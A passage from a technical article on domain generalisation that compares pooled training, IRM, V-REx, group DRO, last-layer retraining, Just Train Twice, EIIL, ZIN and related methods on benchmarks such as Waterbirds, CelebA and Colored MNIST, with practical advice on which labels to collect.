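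With 1,000 examples and $p$ = 0.99, a model that relies on the spurious feature must memorise 10 extra examples if all labels are correct. With 25% wrong labels, it must memorise 255 examples if it relies on the spurious feature and 250 if it doesn't, so the difference falls to 5. If the spurious feature is simpler to learn, that difference may no longer be enough to prevent the model from relying on it. Ten times as much data would raise the difference to 50, which is why Qiao and Low regard more data as a remedy.

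The penalties in IRM and V-REx discourage memorising. With a large penalty weight, IRMv1 pushes the model's score for an example back down once the model becomes too confident. The penalty would still vanish if the model fit the training data completely, as happens in large networks, but a strong penalty makes a complete fit harder to reach. On Colored MNIST with 25% noise and four times the usual training, IRM and V-REx memorised much less than pooled training and group DRO did. Without noise, pooled training was competitive.

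The advantage mostly disappeared on real images. Qiao and Low divided Waterbirds and CelebA into two environments, one with twice as many examples from the rare groups as the other, and tested the methods with and without 10% wrong labels:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, clean | Waterbirds, 10% noise | CelebA, clean | CelebA, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 81.5 | 64.6 | 71.7 | 65.4 |
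| Group DRO | 82.6 | 65.6 | 71.9 | 61.7 |
| IRM | 78.5 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 62.4 |
| V-REx | 78.3 | 66.6 | 73.9 | 69.9 |

V-REx did best with noisy labels on both datasets, but when the four groups served as environments, it scored two to three points below pooled training. On Waterbirds, the noise lowered every method's score by at least 11 points, a much larger effect than the choice of method had. On four DomainBed datasets with added noise, Mixup did best, which trains on blends of two images and doesn't need domain labels.

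Qiao and Low suggest several reasons. Pretrained networks need few training steps, which leaves less time for memorising. Gender, the spurious feature, may also be harder to learn from photographs than blond hair, the real one. And the two environments differed by less than two percentage points in how often the spurious feature agreed with the label, compared with ten in Colored MNIST, so the invariance methods had little variation to use.

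Label noise can also reverse the rising line, so that models with higher accuracy in training environments have lower accuracy at test. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found this after adding enough wrong labels to Colored MNIST and to a set of satellite images. On the satellite images, the line still rose when training stopped before the network had fitted the wrong labels. Whether a benchmark shows the rising line therefore depends partly on label quality and training length, as well as on the shift.

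### A learning-theory defence of pooled training

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, defend pooled training without assuming that one classifier suits all domains. They assume that training and test domains are random draws from the same population. With $n$ training domains and $m$ examples from each, the following holds for every model $f$ in the class under consideration, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$:

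$$R^{\text{new}}(f) \leq R^{\text{train}}(f) + 2\,\mathcal{C}_{mn} + 2\,\mathcal{C}_{n} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R^{\text{new}}$ is the expected error on new domains, and $R^{\text{train}}$ is the error on the training data. $\mathcal{C}$ measures how well the class of models can fit random labels (its Rademacher complexity). Collecting more examples from any domain shrinks the terms with $mn$, but the terms with $n$ alone shrink only when there are more domains.

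Pooled training approaches the best model in its class at a rate of $1/\sqrt{mn} + 1/\sqrt{n}$. Li and colleagues say that a method can be called better in theory only if it converges faster or makes further assumptions about how the data arise. IRM makes such assumptions.

The form of the bound is useful, but its values are far too loose for planning. At 90% confidence, the last term alone is 2.35 for three training domains, although an error rate can't exceed 1. It is still 0.23 for the 323 camera traps in WILDS and drops below 0.1 only at about 1,660 domains.

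A model's average error across domains can also be a poor guide to its error on a single new domain. If the average is 10% and the standard deviation between domains is 5 points, Li and colleagues' inequality guarantees only that at least 95% of domains have an error below 32%.

They conclude that domain generalisation needs simpler or more strongly regularised models than ordinary prediction does, and that users should choose the strength of regularisation by validating on held-out domains. Their experiments with linear classifiers on fixed features support this. In DomainBed, validating on held-out domains gave worse results than pooled validation, which they attribute to the difficulty of controlling the complexity of deep networks with a small search. Following their advice still requires domain labels, but for choosing the model instead of training it.

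### Questions to ask before paying for labels

1. **Would two domains give the same input different labels?** Have several people in each of a few domains label the same few hundred inputs. Disagreement within a domain doesn't count, because domain metadata can't explain it. With two classes, the possible gain on an input is the share of domains that the pooled prediction gets wrong, times their average margin. If this is close to zero, as it should be on PACS, metadata can only make up for a model that is too simple.

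2. **What will the model know about a new domain when it makes a prediction?** If it gets only the input, no training method can beat the pooled limit on average over similar domains. In the annotator experiment, the three methods that used domain labels only in training did no better than pooled training.

3. **Do models that do better in the training domains also do better in a domain left out?** Train a few dozen varied models and plot the two accuracies. If they rise together, choosing the most accurate pooled model is reasonable. Make the same plot for subsets that matter, such as untreated patients, since the chest X-rays had a strong positive correlation overall and a negative one for most patients.

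4. **Could a correlation weaken or reverse where the model will run?** The clinical experiments suggest that the reversal has to be severe before environment labels pay. If only the proportions of known groups will change, group labels may be the better purchase, as group DRO's lead on MultiNLI suggests.

5. **Do the training environments disagree about that correlation?** The range of correlations that Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring can answer this. They summarise it by the median over all features, but it is sensible to look at the suspected feature separately, because a median can hide one feature that varies a lot. A difference of ten points was enough on Colored MNIST, while less than two points gave IRM no consistent advantage on Waterbirds and CelebA.

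6. **How many class labels are wrong?** On Waterbirds, 10% noise cost pooled training 17 points, and no method that used environment labels recovered more than two of them. Correcting class labels is probably the better use of an annotation budget in such a case.

7. **Can the project add domains?** More examples from the same three hospitals leave the terms in Li and colleagues' bound that depend only on the number of domains unchanged. With dozens of hospitals, a team can also set some aside for validation, so recording the hospital is worthwhile even if the final model comes from pooled training.

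## Working with few labels or none

A team without group labels for its training set can get most of the benefit of having them by labelling a validation set and using it to retrain the last layer of an ordinary network. Methods that need fewer labels rely instead on an assumption, usually that a network trained on pooled data has learned the spurious feature. When the assumption is wrong, these methods can do far worse than simply training on pooled data.

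### Retraining the last layer

A network that does badly on rare groups may still compute the features needed to classify them. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and measured a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey. The same change raised the accuracy of a network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but their last layer gave the background too much weight.

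The remedy, deep feature reweighting, works as follows:

1. Train a network on the pooled data without group labels.
2. Take a validation set with group labels. Keep every example from its smallest group and an equal number from each of the others.
3. Freeze the network and fit a new last layer on this balanced subset, which amounts to logistic regression on the network's features.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ten random subsets and average the resulting weights.

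On Waterbirds, each balanced subset has about 500 images, but finding the rare images means labelling all 1,199 in the validation set. For MultiNLI, the balanced subset has 3,678 examples and the whole validation set has 82,462.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
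| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Last-layer retraining averages 81.5% and group DRO 82.0%, although group DRO also needs a group label for every training example. Retraining leads pooled training by 21 points, but the pooled model was tuned without group labels. A pooled model tuned with them averaged 73.5% in experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, which would reduce the gain to about 8 points. Retraining also lowers average accuracy by about 4 points on Waterbirds and CelebA.

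Much of the gain comes from simply having balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues also fine-tuned an entire ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced validation images, without using the training set. This gave 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, so the 4,795 Waterbirds training images added only 3.6 points.

The method works better when the network hasn't already trained on the examples used for the last layer. With balanced training examples instead of validation examples, accuracy was only 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments. The network had probably memorised some of the rare training examples, so their features were a poor guide to those of new examples. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy rose to 89.0% and 66.5% when Kirichenko and colleagues kept the rare groups out of the first stage and used them only for the last layer.

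### When the features are missing

Last-layer retraining assumes that the network trained on pooled data already computes the stable features. Without ImageNet pretraining, it reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, which has too few images for a network to learn about birds from scratch. It reached 85.0% on CelebA, also without pretraining, but CelebA is 34 times as large.

The method also had limited success in making ImageNet networks rely more on shape. These networks tend to classify by texture, so they may classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. On images where shape and texture conflict, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape 21% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81%.

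In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that a network can discard useful attributes before the last layer. They therefore fit the new classifier on selected features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

A model trained on a small set of group labels can also predict the missing ones. *BARACK* (2022) trains such a model, then runs group DRO with the predicted groups. On CelebA, 16 labelled training examples per group were enough to beat methods that use no group information. Group DRO trained on the labelled examples alone did much worse.

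### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network with extra copies of the examples that a briefly trained first network misclassified. The method assumes that the first network relies on the spurious feature, so that its mistakes come mainly from the groups where that feature misleads. Worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds, 81.1% on CelebA, 72.6% on MultiNLI and 69.3% on CivilComments. On average, this closed 75% of the gap between pooled training and group DRO.

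The mistakes on Waterbirds fit the assumption only partly. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| Group | Training images | Misclassified by the first network |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 |

More than half of the images misclassified in the first stage of Just Train Twice show waterbirds on water, where the background matches the bird. The network probably misclassifies them because waterbirds are the rarer class. When Liu and colleagues removed these images from the extra copies, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they replaced every misclassified image with a random one from the same group, it fell only to 86.0%. The method therefore seems to work by roughly balancing the data across classes as well as groups. This may be why reweighting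 the classes did slightly better than Just Train Twice in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues. Just Train Twice also varied a lot on CelebA in those experiments (75.6%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points).

Accuracy depends heavily on the length of the first training stage. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 epochs worked well, but much shorter or longer training lowered accuracy. Finding a good length requires group labels in the validation set. When Liu and colleagues tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA.

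A small validation set can be enough. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, the method reached 86.9% accuracy. With a twentieth, accuracy dropped to 76.0%, presumably because only six or seven images of waterbirds on land remained. On CelebA, a twentieth was still 993 images, and accuracy didn't drop.

### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use a first model to create environments for methods such as IRM. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

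1. Train a reference model on the pooled data and freeze it.
2. Divide the training examples into two environments so that the reference model violates invariance as much as possible.
3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or group DRO.

In step 2, each example $i$ gets a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. The reference model $\Phi$ then has the risk

$$\tilde R^e(\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i q_i(e)\, \ell\big(\Phi(x_i), y_i\big)$$

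and the algorithm adjusts the probabilities to make the IRMv1 penalty as large as possible. IRM uses the same penalty in the opposite direction, changing the model to make it small.

On Colored MNIST, the reference model predicts the label from colour. The most extreme division puts the 85% of images where colour agrees with the label into one environment and the remaining 15% into the other. Colour is then always right in one environment and always wrong in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. In the original environments, colour is right 80% and 90% of the time, which is a much weaker signal that colour is unreliable. This may explain why EIIL scored 68.4% on the test environment and IRM with the original environment labels only 65.5%, though the difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

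EIIL can also help when the reference model uses a mixture of features. On Waterbirds, with group DRO in step 3, it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%. Group DRO with true group labels reached 84.6%. EIIL worked better when Creager and colleagues stopped training the reference model early, probably because networks learn the background first. On CivilComments, EIIL reached 67.0%, compared with 61.6% for pooled training and 69.8% for group DRO.

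These results still depended on labels for tuning. On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues chose every method's hyperparameters by worst-group validation accuracy. Elsewhere they reused settings from earlier work where they could, and Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen their Colored MNIST settings using test results.

Creager and colleagues also showed when EIIL fails. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in the pooled Colored MNIST data, so it predicts the label better than shape does only if more than 15% of the labels are wrong. They varied the share of wrong labels, which is usually 25%. EIIL matched or beat IRM when the share was above 20%. When it was below 10%, the reference model learned shape, and EIIL failed while pooled training did well. EIIL did well at every noise level when they programmed the reference model to follow colour.

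### What happens when colour is the stable feature

Lin and colleagues test the assumption on a harder version of Colored MNIST, which reverses the roles of shape and colour. It follows the process in their two-process example where $X_2$ is stable. Colour is the stable feature and predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, while shape is spurious, but the pooled data have the same proportions as in the original.

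The comparison includes Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased network alongside a second one and gives the second more weight on examples that the first finds hard:

| Test accuracy (%) | Environment labels | Shape stable | Colour stable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 | 47.3 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2 | 74.2 | 47.7 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 | 42.5 |
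| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 | 75.6 |

EIIL seems to have learned shape on both datasets. Its reference model relied on colour, so EIIL treated colour as the spurious feature, which was right for the original dataset but wrong for the reversed one. Its average performance across the two was slightly worse than that of pooled training. Only IRM, which used the labels, did well on both.

The same reasoning applies to Just Train Twice, although Lin and colleagues didn't test it. If the first network relies on a stable feature, it misclassifies the examples where that feature predicts the wrong label. Training the second network on extra copies of those examples teaches it to rely less on the feature.

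Before using either method, a team should therefore have some evidence that its pooled model relies on something spurious. Creager and colleagues suggest looking for a reference model that does much worse on validation data with the kind of shift expected in use. This check needs labelled examples from a shifted environment, but not group labels for them.

### Learning a partition from time or place

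Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, infers environments from auxiliary information $Z$, such as the time or place of a photograph. A small neural network $\rho$ receives only $Z$ and assigns each example to one of $K$ environments, usually two. The objective is

$$\min_{\omega, \Phi} \; \max_{\rho,\, \omega_1, \dots, \omega_K} \; R(\omega, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega, \Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k, \Phi) \Big]$$

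Here $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments, $\omega_k$ is a separate classifier for environment $k$, and $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ is the part of the loss that comes from that environment. The bracket measures how much lower that part of the loss would be if environment $k$ had its own classifier. If the features are stable, the difference is zero. The network $\rho$ is trained to find the division into environments that makes these differences largest, while the features $\Phi$ are trained to make them small.

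Suppose each Colored MNIST image came with a date that revealed its environment. A classifier that uses only colour has a logistic loss of 0.423 on the pooled data. Separate colour classifiers for the two environments could be 80% confident in one and 90% in the other, which lowers the average loss to 0.413. The penalty for colour is the difference, about 0.010. A classifier that uses only shape has a higher loss, 0.562, but no penalty. The objective is lower for shape than for colour once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.140/0.010, or about 14.

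The restriction to $Z$ is essential. If $\rho$ could assign every image freely, it could put all images with label 0 in one environment and all images with label 1 in the other, and every feature would then look unstable. Lin and colleagues prove that free assignment, which EIIL uses, violates their condition that the environment adds no information about the label once the stable features are known.

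In a simulation, the stable feature predicted the label 90% of the time. The spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. Given the time of each example, ZIN scored 85.4% on the worst test environment, almost the same as IRM with the true environments (85.5%). Pooled training scored 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%.

ZIN also did well at predicting house prices. Lin and colleagues trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950, tested on those built in the following 50 years, and used the year of construction as $Z$. Mean squared error in the worst test period was 0.48 for ZIN and 0.67 for pooled training. IRM, with each decade as an environment, reached 0.68, so the learned division was more useful than the obvious division by decade. Giving EIIL the year didn't help, and its error was above 1.3 either way.

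The choice of $Z$ can matter as much as the method. On a land-cover task with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa, ZIN reached 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate, which partly predicts land cover. Pooled training reached 58.3% and EIIL reached 64.8%, so EIIL's assumption may have held on this task.

A third experiment used CelebA photographs to predict whether a person is smiling, with gender as the spurious attribute. ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one other attribute as $Z$, no better than pooled training. It rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% using gender. A team that had to pay for annotation would therefore do better to label gender than the seven other attributes. One of the seven, high cheekbones, is probably an effect of smiling, which would violate an assumption of the theory.

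ZIN needs no environment labels, but the user still has to choose the penalty weight $\lambda$. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) presents a successor that learns this weight during training. A second set of parameters controls the weight and is trained to increase the penalty, while the features are trained to reduce the total loss. The paper reports better results than with a fixed weight in most situations. This doesn't remove the choice entirely. A larger weight always increases a positive penalty, so the bounds on those parameters and their learning rate determine how large the weight becomes.

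### Only one training domain

With a single source domain there are no environments to compare, so most methods create artificial ones by altering the training images. Some change an image's colours and textures, and others search for alterations that the current model handles poorly. Xu, Cheng and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) that such alterations can't produce styles very different from the source.

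They use a pretrained text-to-image model instead. Some styles are hard to describe in words, so their method learns prompts as vectors:

1. For each class, learn a vector that makes the image model produce that class when inserted into "a photo of a …".
2. Start a collection of styles with a few that people have described in words.
3. Learn a new style vector whose images still show the right class but don't resemble the styles in the collection.
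4. Add it to the collection and repeat.
5. Train the classifier on the original images and the generated ones together.

The loss in step 3 is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the estimated probability that an image has stored style $i$. As written, the second term may not have its intended effect. The probabilities add up to 1, so with two stored styles, an image equally unlike both has $p = (0.5, 0.5)$ and a sum of −1.4. An image with $p = (0.99, 0.01)$ has a sum of −4.6. Minimising the loss therefore favours an image much closer to one stored style than to the other.

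Xu and colleagues report better results than earlier single-domain methods. Their approach assumes that the generated styles resemble the eventual test domain and that changing the style leaves the class intact. The second assumption is plausible for a drawing of a dog, but on a tissue slide the image model could alter the details that distinguish a tumour from healthy tissue. The image model was also trained on many domains, so the classifier indirectly benefits from far more than one.

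Target domains are by definition unavailable during training, so validation should not use their labels. With only one training domain, none can be held out for validation, which makes it hard to choose $\lambda$ or the number of styles.

### When to ignore group labels

Group labels can contain so many errors that retraining the last layer with them is hardly better than ignoring them. Suppose a team has held-out images of waterbirds with the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, where 95% have a water background. It draws equal numbers labelled "land" and "water" so that the background no longer predicts the class. With wrong labels, the balance is only apparent:

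| Wrong background labels | Waterbirds in the balanced set that are really on water |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 5% | 75% |
| 20% | 91% |
| Labels ignored | 95% |

Labels with a 5% error rate still remove a good part of the correlation, but labels with a 20% error rate remove almost none of it and aren't worth paying for.

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) studies last-layer retraining without group labels. The simplest version balances only the classes in the held-out data, so it needs no group labels even for model selection, but it leaves the correlation between class and background in place.

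A more selective version, SELF, uses a copy of the network from earlier in training to help choose the examples for retraining. It needs group labels only for model selection, and 1% of the usual validation labels were enough. Just Train Twice assumes that worst-group accuracy is low early in training and then improves, but SELF also worked when it started high and later fell, as on CivilComments.

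If a team has reliable group labels for validation, Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using them to fit the model as well as to tune it. This seems sensible as long as some labelled data remain for a final test.

### Results from late 2025 and 2026

The best recent results without group labels in training still depend on labels in validation. In ProME (2026), Wang and colleagues need validation labels to refit the last layer and select the network. Before that, they infer environments from the network's own features:

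1. Train briefly on the pooled data, then compute the average features of each class.
2. Measure how much closer each example is to the average of its own class than to that of the other class.
3. Split the examples at the median of this margin, and train with the penalties of IRMv1 and V-REx across the two halves.

Like EIIL, this method assumes that the network learns the spurious feature first, so that most examples with small margins are ones where that feature predicts the wrong label. A median split isolates rare groups poorly. Only 240 of the Waterbirds training images have a misleading background, so even if all of them fell in the small-margin half, they would make up only 10% of it. They made up nearly half of the mistakes that Just Train Twice collected.

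ProME reaches a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. The 2022 version of last-layer retraining reached 92.9%, 88.3% and 70.1%, so most of the improvement is on CivilComments.

The SCER method of Park and colleagues, from late 2025, uses group labels in both training and validation. It scores about two points lower than ProME on Waterbirds and two points higher on CelebA. On these two datasets, labelling the whole training set as well as the validation set therefore seems to improve scores by at most a couple of points.

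### The options compared

| Method | Labels for training | Labels for validation | Assumption | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | None for the network | Groups, to fit and tune the last layer | The pooled network computes the stable features | 53.9% on Waterbirds without pretraining |
| ProME | None for the network | Groups, to fit, tune and select | The network learns the spurious feature first | Inferred environments add little on Waterbirds after refitting |
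| Just Train Twice | None | Groups, to tune | Early mistakes come mainly from rare groups | 40.6% on CelebA when tuned for average accuracy |
| SELF | None | Groups, but 1% of the usual number is enough | An earlier copy of the network helps to find useful examples | Loses its guide to model selection without any group labels |
| EIIL | None | Groups on CivilComments, reused settings elsewhere | The reference model relies on the spurious feature | 17.8% when colour is the stable feature |
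| ZIN | Time, place or other metadata | None by design, but $\lambda$ needs choosing | The metadata reveal changes in spurious features only | No gain on CelebA with one attribute |
| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | None | None | Balancing classes is enough | Leaves correlations within each class unchanged |
| Generated styles | None, since there is one domain | None from the target domains | Generated styles cover the shift and preserve the class | Shifts that the image model cannot produce |
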